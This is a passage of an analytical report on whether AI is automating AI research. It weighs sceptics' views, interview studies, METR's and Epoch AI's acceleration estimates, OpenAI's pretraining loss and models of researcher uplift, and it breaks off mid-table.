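Patel also asked his guests why an intelligence explosion might not have happened by 2036. Schulman said that new models amaze people at first and start to seem dull after some use, and that poor judgment might make this cycle repeat more times than people expect. O'Neill said further progress might need a new underlying method, which current AI might be unable to invent. Schulman, at least, thinks such a delay is unlikely. He expects AI to surpass top experts at all work done on a computer within three to four years, and the dates surprised Lambert, who had agreed with most of the technical discussion. The two accounts of the conversation differ on when AI researchers' productivity might rise tenfold. 张 writes that all three found it credible within two years, while the GPT-6-written summary that Lambert published puts O'Neill's estimate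 at five to ten years.

The argument from checking is strongest for sciences with slow experiments, and AI research may be an unusually favourable case for automation. Lambert points out that much of the work of training and running models is easy to measure: the number of words a chip processes per second, for instance, or the cost of an answer. Pretraining loss is easy to measure as well. Kapoor and Narayanan expect rapid progress of this kind but don't believe that it will lead to explosive progress overall. They present this as their view, not as a finding, and say that how far AI companies can get on verifiable tasks alone is still an open question. Tom Reed goes further in the other direction. The thesis of Reed's *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) is that even the full automation of AI research would not be enough for superintelligence. (Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being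 a good measure once people aim at it.)

### From automated tasks to faster progress

In September 2026 Anthropic published the chart showing Claude leading about a quarter of its research work. Narayanan praised the company's openness but objected to the conclusions people were drawing. He wrote that people can delegate a task to AI without automating it, and can automate every task in a process without automating the process itself. Automating the process would not necessarily speed up progress, and even if it did, that faster progress would not necessarily cause further acceleration.

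Software engineering is Narayanan's main precedent. A year earlier, many people had hoped or feared that once AI wrote nearly all the code, software output would explode and engineers would become obsolete. Many teams have since reached that point. They release software moderately faster and still need engineers. It is unclear whether users are better off, and the teams are finding problems with code quality, maintenance and burnout. Narayanan expects the same at AI companies as the share of work that Claude leads rises toward 100%. He expects AI to take over whatever people understand well enough to write down as a task, while people do the work between those tasks, which is hard to define but essential.

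Narayanan adds that science as a whole has been slowing down by most measures, while individual scientists have become more productive. Productivity is easy to see, but real progress often becomes clear only in hindsight, so institutions reward productivity instead. AI could make this worse if everyone uses similar models and arrives at similar ideas. His argument does not rely on his own team's evidence that agents have poor judgment, because he thinks AI may soon overcome those limits. He and Kapoor also expect bottlenecks that nobody has noticed yet. For example, AI companies did not realise how much energy infrastructure they would need until they were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres.

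The software precedent is a reasonable starting point, but it is a weaker analogy than it looks. An AI company can measure within weeks whether a new training method gives it a better model, whereas users' satisfaction with software is hard to measure and depends on many things besides the code. If METR is right that Anthropic's models have been improving at double the old pace, mostly thanks to AI, then automation is already producing the faster progress that Narayanan says it need not produce. Salvaggio, in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), gives sceptics reasons to be wary of that estimate, noting that Anthropic commissioned the assessment, kept the most useful evidence from the public and was about to sell shares on the stock market. This conflict of interest is a good reason to want the evidence published, but it does not make the estimate wrong.

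### What researchers say in interviews

Many AI researchers are sceptical of an intelligence explosion, but few reject the idea outright. Field, Douglas and Krueger, in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), interviewed 25 researchers at leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. In 16 interviews, however, researchers doubted that this would lead to explosive growth, because of technical constraints. Computing power came up as a limit in 11 interviews and data in five. Twenty of the 25 considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, so a good number of them held both views.

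Fifteen of them separated having ideas from carrying them out, and often expected ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought that producing ideas was easy and that the obstacle was telling good ones from bad. One doctoral student said training might not help much with this, because most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, while models tend to learn what is typical of their data. The student added that even experts with decades of experience struggle to recognise the exceptions. A scientist at one of the leading companies said people imagine that someone will one day switch self-improvement on, when it is already happening and looks gradual.

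Academics were more sceptical than researchers at the leading companies, most of whom saw a fairly clear path to automation through gradual improvements. Company researchers said they had watched progress up close for years and had seen one sceptical argument after another turn out false. Academics work in a culture that rewards criticism, and one said anyone who raised the subject risked looking like "a bit of a crackpot". More sceptical participants pointed out that companies have a reason to exaggerate, because they want to impress investors. Company researchers themselves mentioned that strong believers are more likely to take jobs there. These explanations could all be true, so it is hard to learn much from the split alone.

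The study cannot show how common each opinion is. Field and colleagues chose the 182 researchers they invited partly through personal recommendations, and one person classified most of the answers, with help from Claude. The study also predates the rapid improvements of 2026. Its most useful part today may be what the researchers said would change their minds. They most often mentioned coding, where AI has since come much closer to what they described. One professor, for example, wanted a model that could write 10,000 lines of code without an error. Others wanted evidence of judgment. The student who worried about exceptional ideas wanted to see an AI propose a new way of refining models after pretraining and show that it worked on a large model. The agents in Anthropic's safety experiment only partly met that test, because their result did not carry over to a production model.

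### The record of sceptical predictions

The table compares some of the sceptics' forecasts with what had happened by December 2026.

| Forecast | Date | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Tools will automate 80–90% of research engineers' work within one to three years (Interconnects) | October 2025 | Open, and moving quickly in that direction |
| 2026 will feel like a huge step (Interconnects) | March 2026 | Correct |
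| It is unclear what models will master in 2026 beyond coding and using a computer through typed commands (Interconnects) | March 2026 | Overtaken by mathematics |
| Progress will not begin to take off in 2026 (Interconnects) | March 2026 | Disputed since METR's assessment of Anthropic |
| AI will advance quickly where success is easy to check (AI as Normal Technology) | Summer 2026 | Correct |
| Automating every task in most office jobs will cause no sudden change (Narayanan) | September 2026 | Untested |

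Mathematics was the biggest surprise. In March Lambert found another big step by language models "hard to imagine", though he did expect them to master some new kinds of task. By November AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem. Lambert had already argued in September that mathematics is an exception because a proof can be checked completely. In fields where people can check only part of the work, he argued, current methods do not carry over well to harder and unfamiliar problems. This argument is plausible for much of science and business, but it is weaker for AI research, where so much can be measured.

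The same results undercut an argument Patel had made a year earlier. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* he wondered why people who expected human-level AI soon were also enthusiastic about training models on one skill after another. He reasoned that if models would soon learn on the job as people do, this training was pointless, and if they wouldn't, human-level AI was not close. But AI went on to do extraordinary mathematics without first gaining that ability. By November 2026 Patel was arguing that a similar surge of progress was coming in AI development.

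Kapoor and Narayanan can fairly say that 2026 went as they expected, with the largest gains in mathematics and code, where results are easiest to check. The year's most famous results are therefore a weak test of their claim about open-ended research. The direct evidence for that claim comes from two research projects, and Kapoor and Narayanan plan to repeat the test regularly with new models.

Lambert's view implies that in 2027 engineering will be much faster, models cheaper and experiments quicker, but people will still supply the important new ideas, and progress will not accelerate further once companies have made the easy gains. Narayanan's view implies that AI could come to lead nearly all the measurable tasks at a company like Anthropic without a sudden change in the pace of progress. That prediction may be tested soon, because Benjamin Todd's extrapolation suggests Claude could plausibly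 be doing nearly all of Anthropic's research by the end of 2027. The software precedent will have held if Anthropic's models keep improving at their present rate as the share of work that Claude leads approaches 100%, and it will have failed if they improve faster and faster as that share rises, even if people are still doing the work in between.

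## Whether progress has already sped up

AI progress probably sped up in 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. The evidence is strong in coding and mathematics but weak elsewhere. A second speedup beginning in late 2025 or early 2026 is much less certain. OpenAI's pretraining loss and METR's assessment of Anthropic both suggest one, but measures that cover all developers show a smaller change over this period, or none.

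### Time horizon

In its January 2026 revision, METR got the same long-run doubling time as in its 2025 paper, 196 days or about seven months, partly because it had to reuse the old scores for the earliest models. The doubling time falls to 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. Over a year, horizons would grow 3.6-fold with a doubling time of 196 days, 7-fold with 131 days and 17-fold with 89 days.

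A bend would produce this pattern, but so would choosing a start date just before a chance run of strong models. METR's confidence intervals only partly distinguish the two explanations. On the new tasks, the interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, just below the original interval for the whole period, 162 to 223 days. On the old tasks, the interval since 2023 was 129 to 211 days, which overlaps heavily with the whole-period one. METR published no interval for the 89-day figure, which covers the shortest period and so depends on the fewest models.

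Some of the apparent speed-up came from changes to METR's tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53. With the new set, its estimates fell by 35% and 57% for two 2023 versions of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5, which made the trend steeper. METR considers the new tasks better overall but suspects that their difficulty is distributed slightly differently.

The uneven scale that Nguyen and Fithian found may account for some of the speed-up. Models crossed most of the easier range, from 2 to 30 minutes, between the original GPT-4, whose horizon was about 3.5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose horizon was an hour. But progress stayed fast afterwards, in a range where the scale is close to even. Between February and November 2025, the horizon of Anthropic's best model rose from 60 minutes to 320, doubling about every 113 days. This estimate is rough because it uses only two models.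 If the true horizon of the later one, Claude Opus 4.5, was at the bottom of its interval, 170 minutes, the doubling time would be six months, close to the old rate.

The estimated human times are a smaller problem for the trend, since the doubling time barely changed when ErnestScribbler allowed for their uncertainty. METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest people, but ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias because METR had not released the necessary data. If so, a typical professional would take longer on those tasks than METR estimated, recent models' horizons are too low, and the real trend is faster than the measured one.

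The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues, which uses longer tasks, estimates a doubling time of about 3.6 months, between the January estimates for models since 2023 and since 2024. On this measure, progress has kept the faster pace of the reasoning-model period without clearly speeding up again.

### The comparison of curves

Epoch AI's April 2026 study tested for acceleration on four measures: its own capabilities index, METR's time horizon, an index combining several mathematics benchmarks, and one based on WeirdML, a coding benchmark. On the first three, progress had clearly sped up compared with a single straight line from 2023 onward. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, fit the data best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

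Choosing a convenient starting date would affect this result less than it would METR's doubling times, because models are assigned to trend lines by type. To check whether one unusual model could be responsible, the researchers dropped observations one at a time, or in short blocks, and looked at whether a different curve then predicted best. They also prepared the data in four ways, including one that prevents a busier release schedule from looking like faster progress. Their broad conclusions held in every case.

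WeirdML showed no acceleration, and Epoch AI offers two explanations. One is that the benchmark allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their recent training on working under such limits. The other is that only about a year of WeirdML data predates reasoning models, which is too little to detect a modest change. If the first explanation is right, the acceleration on the other three measures may not extend to other kinds of work. Those measures consist mainly of programming and mathematics, which developers have deliberately targeted with reinforcement learning. If progress did not speed up on a coding benchmark outside that effort, it may not have sped up on work that is harder to check either.

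The study supports a bend around 2024, but it appeared nine days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, so it cannot settle what happened in 2026.

### Inside Anthropic

The main evidence for a second bend comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the assessment, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but AI companies give it access to their models and free usage. It runs on donations, according to Chan and Huamani's Associated Press article, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

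METR disclosed several weaknesses in the process. Midway through, Anthropic withdrew from a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised the redactions.

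Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, but METR kept the right to disclose any removals and to say whether a finding depended heavily on the missing material. The redactions covered key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers, which is plausible for data of this kind.

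Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. He may be right, and he notes that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, which makes wishful interpretation less likely. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together, so it may not all point the same way.

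The evidence open to outsiders is the trend in the AECI, Anthropic's internal index. METR found that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval applies only to METR's main method. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and the low end would mean almost no acceleration. Taking all its evidence together, METR estimated that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as before, and said that 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it.

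### Why the whole field gives a smaller figure

When METR included models from all developers, the ratio of the recent pace of improvement to the earlier pace fell from 1.9 to 1.4. The recent trend on Anthropic's index is about 29 points a year, so a ratio of 1.9 implies an earlier pace of about 15 points a year. With the same recent pace, a ratio of 1.4 would imply an earlier pace of about 21. The two results may therefore differ mostly in how fast models were improving before October 2025.

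METR suggests two ways to interpret it. The data may understate Anthropic's earlier progress, in which case the baseline is too low, 1.9 exaggerates the change, and 1.4 is closer to the truth. Alternatively, Anthropic may have tuned its models to benchmarks less than its competitors did. Tuning could have inflated the other companies' earlier gains and made the field's old pace look faster than it was, in which case 1.9 would be the better estimate. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's further caution that Anthropic's recent models may be overfitted to benchmarks, which would make 1.9 too high.

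The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offers another explanation in a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024). nostalgebraist separated the capabilities index by company and found that the 2024 bend came from OpenAI, which pulled ahead and set the pace for the field. Anthropic's models showed no speed-up at the time, but sped up by about the same amount in late 2025. Each company's progress roughly doubled in speed once, so the leading edge of the field is not moving four times as fast as it did originally. Anthropic may have been late in getting the gains from large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI got in 2024.

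The data for individual companies are sparse, but this account fits METR's lower figure well. METR's baseline begins in March 2024, so it includes much of OpenAI's faster period. Adding OpenAI's models raises the old pace and shrinks the ratio. For forecasters asking whether progress across the whole field has sped up a second time, 1.4 is therefore more relevant than 1.9. A speedup that small could mostly disappear under a different analysis.

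### One exceptional model

For much of 2026, the case for a new trend at Anthropic depended on a single model. Mythos Preview appeared in April, only two months after its predecessor, but was about six months of progress ahead of it on Anthropic's index. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thought it was too early to tell what this meant. The model might be a fluke, Anthropic might be catching up after lagging behind, or the model might have used an unusually large increase in training compute that the company could not repeat. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggested to Todd that it was about five times as large.

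Anthropic's own fits that spring show how much one model can affect the estimate. When the company placed the break at Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, a speed-up of 1.9 times. When it placed the break one model later, at Opus 4.6, growth rose from 15.7 points a year to 67.4, a speed-up of 4.3 times. The second estimate is higher mainly because Mythos dominates the shorter period after the later break.

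Later models make it harder to dismiss the change as a single jump. Mowshowitz grants that the public models alone could fit a one-time step at Mythos, with the same slope before and after it. But several unreleased models that METR included are too high to fit that pattern, and including them raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

Some of those extra points may add less information than they seem to. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart in several ways and noticed that two of the unreleased models had the same dates as public ones. They may be different versions of the same pretrained model. Their scores differ from the public ones by only 1.6 or 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at the recent rate. dprkay also found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fit the data quite well. A line fitted through a jump tilts upward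 even if the pace on either side is the same, so allowing for the jump lowers the estimated change in slope. The remaining change is still sizeable, which is decent evidence for a bend at Anthropic, though a smaller one than the headline figure.

Unreleased models can also distort a trend through their dates. A company usually has a model for some time before the public does. If analysts date older models by public release and newer ones by internal use, the newer ones appear earlier on the chart and progress looks faster. At 29 points a year, a two-month difference would amount to nearly 5 points. Analysts can best avoid this by using the same kind of date for every model.

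Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, as METR points out. Saturation usually hides acceleration, because the best models bunch together near 100%. It also makes their scores on the index less reliable. Under the index's formula, a rise from 98% to 99% on a benchmark counts as about 18 times as large a gain in capability as a rise from 50% to 51%. A few questions with ambiguous answers could therefore considerably change the index scores of the best models, which determine whether the trend is bending.

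### OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI's pretraining loss shows the sharpest bend in the record. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the company's data, with a break in February 2026. On those lines, the loss fell by 0.022 per year before the break and 0.156 per year after it, 7.1 times as fast. The annual fall in perplexity rose from about 2% to about 14%. The fitted lines also show a larger reduction in loss in the nine months after the break than in the whole period from GPT-3.5 to the break. The researchers left OpenAI's newest internal model out of the calculation, so the bend does not depend on an unreleased system.

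The loss has been falling between four and ten times as fast as before, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish summary of METR's analyses. These factors are large partly because the earlier rate was close to zero, so even an unexceptional new rate would produce a large ratio. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later.

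The flat period suggests OpenAI may have been catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, similarly described Spud, a model from about March 2026. OpenAI could then have made further rapid gains by using computing power it previously couldn't exploit. gw is not certain this is what happened, but considers it the default explanation and criticises METR for leaving it out.

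Anthropic's record partly supports gw. Kaplan published the company's loss curve on December 4, and METR concluded that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was flat, so Anthropic had less to catch up on. Some of OpenAI's sevenfold change is therefore probably recovery from a bad period. But catching up at OpenAI does not explain why Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster, so the loss data are still modest evidence for a wider bend. If gw is right, OpenAI's loss should fall more slowly once the company has used up its backlog of improvements.

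The measurement is also in doubt. A model reads text in pieces called tokens, and OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens when it moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. The newer method has a larger vocabulary and tends to produce longer tokens, which are harder to predict. If OpenAI did not correct for this, the later models look worse than they should, and progress before 2026 looks slower than it was. The change came too early to have caused the steep fall in 2026 by itself. The philosopher Toby Ord worries more generally that the shape of the graph is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits it tested the models on a small amount of text.

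The loss trend bends in early 2026, but METR found no break then on Epoch AI's capabilities index or on one of its own. The reverse happened in 2024, when OpenAI's models improved faster on Epoch's index while their loss stayed flat. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3, an early reasoning model, had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on the index. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning.

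METR researchers proposed an explanation on December 5, in a note that METR describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports. Benchmark scores depend both on the pretrained model and on how well it uses the text it writes while working on a problem, and the balance between the two has varied over time in OpenAI's models. Progress in pretraining could therefore have sped up in 2026 while gains from longer reasoning slowed, leaving the indexes on their old trend. If so, faster progress in pretraining has not yet made models' overall capabilities improve faster.

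### How many separate findings there are

Several of the estimates use the same data, so not all of them are independent evidence. The speed-ups in the table have different units, so they cannot be ranked by size.

| Comparison | Speed-up | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon since 2023 against 2019–2025 | 1.5 times | METR's tasks |
| Reasoning models against other models | 2 to 3 times | Epoch AI's benchmark scores and METR's tasks |
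| Anthropic's models since October 2025 | 1.9 times | Anthropic's internal index |
| All developers' models since October 2025 | 1.4 times | The same comparison with other developers' models added |
| OpenAI's loss since February 2026 | 7.1 times | OpenAI's private code |

One of Epoch AI's three accelerating measures, for instance, is METR's own time horizon, and another, the mathematics index, draws largely on scores that Epoch AI had already collected, so the three are not separate confirmations of METR's result. The support for a bend in 2024 comes from two fairly separate bodies of data, METR's tasks and Epoch AI's benchmarks. They agree well, but both cover many of the same models and lean towards coding and mathematics.

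The data behind the second bend overlap too. In the spring, Mythos seemed to be on trend in Epoch AI's index and ahead of trend in Anthropic's. Todd treated these as competing measurements while noting that outsiders had calculated the first by converting Anthropic's scores. Both indexes therefore used the same results but compared them with different groups of models. The conversion was also slightly inaccurate, because Anthropic had set the scale using the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The loss records of OpenAI and Anthropic are more independent because they involve no benchmark tasks, but each covers a single company and a different text.

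Revenue is a measure of progress that doesn't rely on the laboratories' tests. Todd calculated that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Combined growth can speed up even when each company grows at a constant rate, because the faster-growing company makes up more of the total each year. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. If one company earns 9 and triples its revenue every year, while another earns 1 and grows tenfold, their total grows 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third. Anthropic's own growth also jumped in the first three months of 2026, to an annual rate of 81-fold. Todd thought it could not sustain that rate because there was not enough computing power. The trend in the best available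 models can also steepen, even if no company speeds up, when a faster-improving company takes the lead, as nostalgebraist thinks Anthropic has done.

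## How much of the speed-up comes from AI itself

AI probably accounts for a large part of the faster progress at Anthropic, but estimates of its share run from under half to about 80%. Outsiders cannot check the higher figure because Anthropic redacted the reasoning behind it.

The cause of a speed-up affects what happens next. A company that suddenly spends far more on training gets future capabilities sooner, as Todd points out, but it can't keep raising its spending at that rate, so progress eventually falls back to its old pace. If AI caused the speed-up, better models could make the next round of research faster still. Anthropic makes the same distinction in its safety policy. As Cotra summarises it, the policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration is met only if progress is twice as fast as it ever was before AI contributed much, and AI is the plausible cause rather than faster growth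 in computing power.

### Labour and experiment compute

To improve AI software, researchers need ideas, code to test them and chips to run the tests. Economists describe this kind of combination with a production function, a formula that turns amounts of inputs into an amount of output. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses one proposed by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

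$$S = L^{0.55} \times C^{0.45}.$$

Here $S$ is the speed of software progress, $L$ is research labour and $C$ is experiment compute, each as a multiple of what it would have been on its old trend. The exponents add to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles the speed. Doubling only one achieves less, because progress requires both researchers to come up with ideas worth testing and chips to test them.

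If AI gives researchers a fourfold uplift and experiment compute stays on trend, software progress is $4^{0.55} \approx 2.1$ times as fast. Doubling the speed through labour alone requires an uplift of $2^{1/0.55} \approx 3.5$. Tripling experiment compute with no uplift would make progress about 1.6 times as fast. The exponents are Greenblatt's rough estimates, and different ones would change all these results.

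A large labour uplift, as this formula uses the term, is hard to achieve. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold uplift as AI help worth as much to a company as having its technical staff do four hours of work every hour, without AI and without burning out. Those staff would have to get through meetings, thinking and writing four times as fast, as well as coding.

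### From doubled progress to a tenfold uplift

Cotra used similar reasoning to work backwards from METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast. She concluded that AI must be speeding up the company's researchers much more than twofold, perhaps tenfold.

The first step separates algorithms from training compute, since effective compute is the product of the two. Suppose effective compute used to grow by 10 units a year on a logarithmic scale, 4 from training compute and 6 from algorithms. If progress doubles to 20 units and training compute still supplies only 4, algorithms have to supply 16, about 2.7 times as many as before. Cotra puts the factor at 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are both uncertain. This step assumes that Anthropic's capabilities index rises in line with effective compute and that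 training compute kept growing at its old rate. METR is confident of the second assumption.

Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute are about equally important, so each has an exponent of 0.5. Labour uplift must then be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or 4 to 9. This result also depends on experiment compute not having grown faster than before.

The last step accounts for good ideas becoming harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Growth in staff and chips was enough to offset this at the old pace. At the new pace, researchers use up ideas faster while the human workforce grows about as fast as before, so AI has to contribute more and more to keep progress from slowing. Cotra estimates that after several months the uplift needs to be about 10, though substantially more or less is plausible.

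The answer depends heavily on these assumptions. The table varies them one at a time and omits the last step, for which Cotra gives no formula.

| Assumption | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|
| Cotra's assumptions | 4 to 9 |
| Greenblatt's exponents instead of equal ones | 3.5 to 7.4 |
| Progress 1.4 times as fast, METR's figure for all developers, instead of twice | About 3 |
| Experiment compute rises by the same factor as labour | 2 to 3 |

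Kwa (2026) gets a low figure in another way, by applying Greenblatt's formula to the overall pace of research without first separating out training compute. A doubling then needs an uplift of only 3.5. Cotra's treatment of training compute seems better, since a company that doubles its overall progress while training compute grows as before must be more than doubling its algorithmic progress. But the last row of the table casts serious doubt on the tenfold figure. If Anthropic gave its researchers more chips as they became more productive, they would need far less help from AI to produce the same result.

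Cotra compares a tenfold uplift, if it is real, to a time warp in which every researcher lives through ten days for each day outside. Having ten times as many researchers would achieve much less, because they would have to divide up and coordinate the work. Cotra doubts that any amount of hiring could have sped Anthropic up this much.

### METR's 80% and the case for a smaller share

Bot Mutiny reports that METR guesses AI causes a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, though METR calls this substantially uncertain. At 80%, if progress is now twice as fast as before, AI alone would have made it about 1.8 times as fast. METR also thinks other factors probably influenced the speed-up when it began in late 2025. In October 2026, AI still could not make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers at Anthropic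 told METR of "signs of life". So most of AI's effect must have come from making people faster.

The finding contradicted some well-informed predictions. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Anthropic's own estimate, published about six weeks before METR's report, was at least 1.5 times. METR saw Anthropic's internal analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, so METR's guess deserves more weight than an outsider's, but outsiders can't tell how METR got from those analyses to 80%.

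Tadepalli argues that AI's share is below half. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but experiment compute is a different budget. When AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, and the company has a strong incentive to give them more chips. Suppose the uplift is $K$ and the company also raises experiment compute by a factor of $K$. Then

$$S = K^{0.55} \times K^{0.45} = K.$$

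On a logarithmic scale, labour contributes 55% of this and experiment compute 45%. If the pace of software progress doubled in this way, the uplift alone would have made it 1.46 times as fast and the extra chips alone 1.37 times. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, reports that dividing METR's 80% in the same proportions gives 44% for AI and 36% for experiment compute, with 20% still unexplained. It also reports that one of the staff METR interviewed said they were held up by ideas and compute, and no longer by code.

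Tadepalli infers the growth in experiment compute from Anthropic's incentives, not from records of what the company did. The calculation also assumes that extra chips cost the same however many the company already uses. That is probably wrong, as Tadepalli concedes, because Anthropic has to buy them or take them from training and customers. In early 2026 Anthropic was growing so fast that Todd doubted it had enough computing power to continue, so every chip it moved to experiments probably reduced its sales. If extra compute gets steeply more expensive, a company will add less of it, and AI will account for more of the speed-up.

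The price would have to rise very steeply to restore METR's figure. In the formula, labour accounts for 80% of the combined effect of a fourfold uplift and added compute only if experiment compute grows by about half. Tadepalli finds it hard to believe that Anthropic would hold back so much for a year, since the leading laboratories constantly decide how to divide their chips. Labour's share would also be larger if its exponent were above 0.55, but Tadepalli thinks the exponent is more likely to be lower. Epoch AI estimates that laboratories spend more on research computing than on staff. If spending on each input is proportional to its contribution, labour contributes less than half.

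Some of this dispute is about how to assign credit. Suppose AI writes the code for a hundred experiments that people would never have had time to write, and Anthropic then finds chips to run them. AI could get credit for the whole gain, since the chips would otherwise have gone to something else. But much of the gain could also be credited to the chips, because most of the hundred ideas would have gone untested without them. Tadepalli suggests that METR may have credited the whole gain to AI. For forecasting, it is often more useful to credit the chips with their share. A company can shift chips from other work to experiments only until there are none left to shift, and after that experiment compute can grow only as fast as its total supply. An acceleration that needs more chips at every step would therefore be harder to sustain than it first appears from METR's 80%.

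### The records that would decide it

Anthropic's total spending on computing does not show whether Tadepalli is right. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You estimates this spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending grew threefold a year. These totals include serving customers and training final models as well as running experiments. They also grew quickly for several years, and fast growth at a constant rate explains steady progress, not an acceleration. For Tadepalli to be right, the growth of Anthropic's experiment compute must have sped up at about the time its models began to improve faster.

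A monthly record of experiment compute since early 2024 would show whether its growth sped up. In September, Anthropic proposed publishing three measurements, including the allocation of computing power, and gave a snapshot of its own figures. But a snapshot can't show a change in growth, and METR did not verify how the company divides its chips. If experiment compute stayed on its old trend while algorithms improved two or three times as fast, Tadepalli's explanation would be wrong. If it jumped for reasons unrelated to AI, such as the arrival of chips ordered long before, even METR's way of assigning credit would give AI a smaller share.

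The record would still not show how much the extra chips contributed. To measure this, Anthropic could give several teams the same amount of compute for experiments but different models, give other teams the same model but different amounts of compute, and compare how much each team improved training efficiency. The teams would need months to produce enough improvements to compare, and few companies would want to slow down some of their researchers for that long.

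### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

OpenAI has published more about how much its researchers use AI each day than about how AI affects their progress. According to OpenAI, by mid-August 2026 the median member of its research organisation was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices outsiders pay, and people at the 90th percentile were using more than $7,000. At the start of the year, the median researcher had made only modest use of coding agents. Because use is so uneven, the benefit to the company depends on whether its heaviest users are working on the most important problems.

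Between January and July, agents also generally became more successful at both the short and long tasks researchers gave them, as judged by another AI system. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was unclear, so the true success rates are lower if many of those were failures.

The record number of experiments per researcher in August could reflect help from AI or growth in OpenAI's computing power, since researchers with more chips run more experiments whether or not AI helps them. Tadepalli raises the same difficulty about Anthropic. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than these figures. Its data are better evidence that AI has changed how researchers work than that it has sped up their results by any particular amount.

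### What eight times as much code implies

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors each added eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa tried to estimate the real gain in a note that some colleagues at METR disagree with.

The simplest version of the calculation assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else. The uplift is then $8^{0.5} \approx 2.8$. This answer barely depends on how well code can substitute for other kinds of work. Kwa gets an uplift of 2.75 if code is a poor substitute and 3.07 if it is a good one. If it is a poor substitute, researchers whose coding gets faster spend more of their time on other work, so they can have produced eight times as much code only if AI made each hour of coding about 23 times as productive.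 If it is a good substitute, they spend nearly all their time coding, and a 4.2-fold gain per hour is enough. The data rule out only a job in which code and other work must stay in fixed proportions, because faster coding could then have at most doubled the amount of code.

This assumes that the new code is as useful as the old. In METR's trial in early 2025, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as much code per task when they could use AI. Kwa takes a value in the middle, allows for AI helping less with the most important code, and gets an uplift of only 1.8 to 2.1. People also build things they would not have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on each other. Kwa estimates an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone, which makes software progress 1.7 times as fast under Greenblatt's formula. The uplift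 is higher if AI also speeds up the rest of the job.

The same calculation gives a rough history of AI's contribution. Kwa supplies the code figures, and the simple formulas above give the rest.

| Period | Code per person, against 2021–2024 | Labour uplift | Software progress, with experiment compute on trend |
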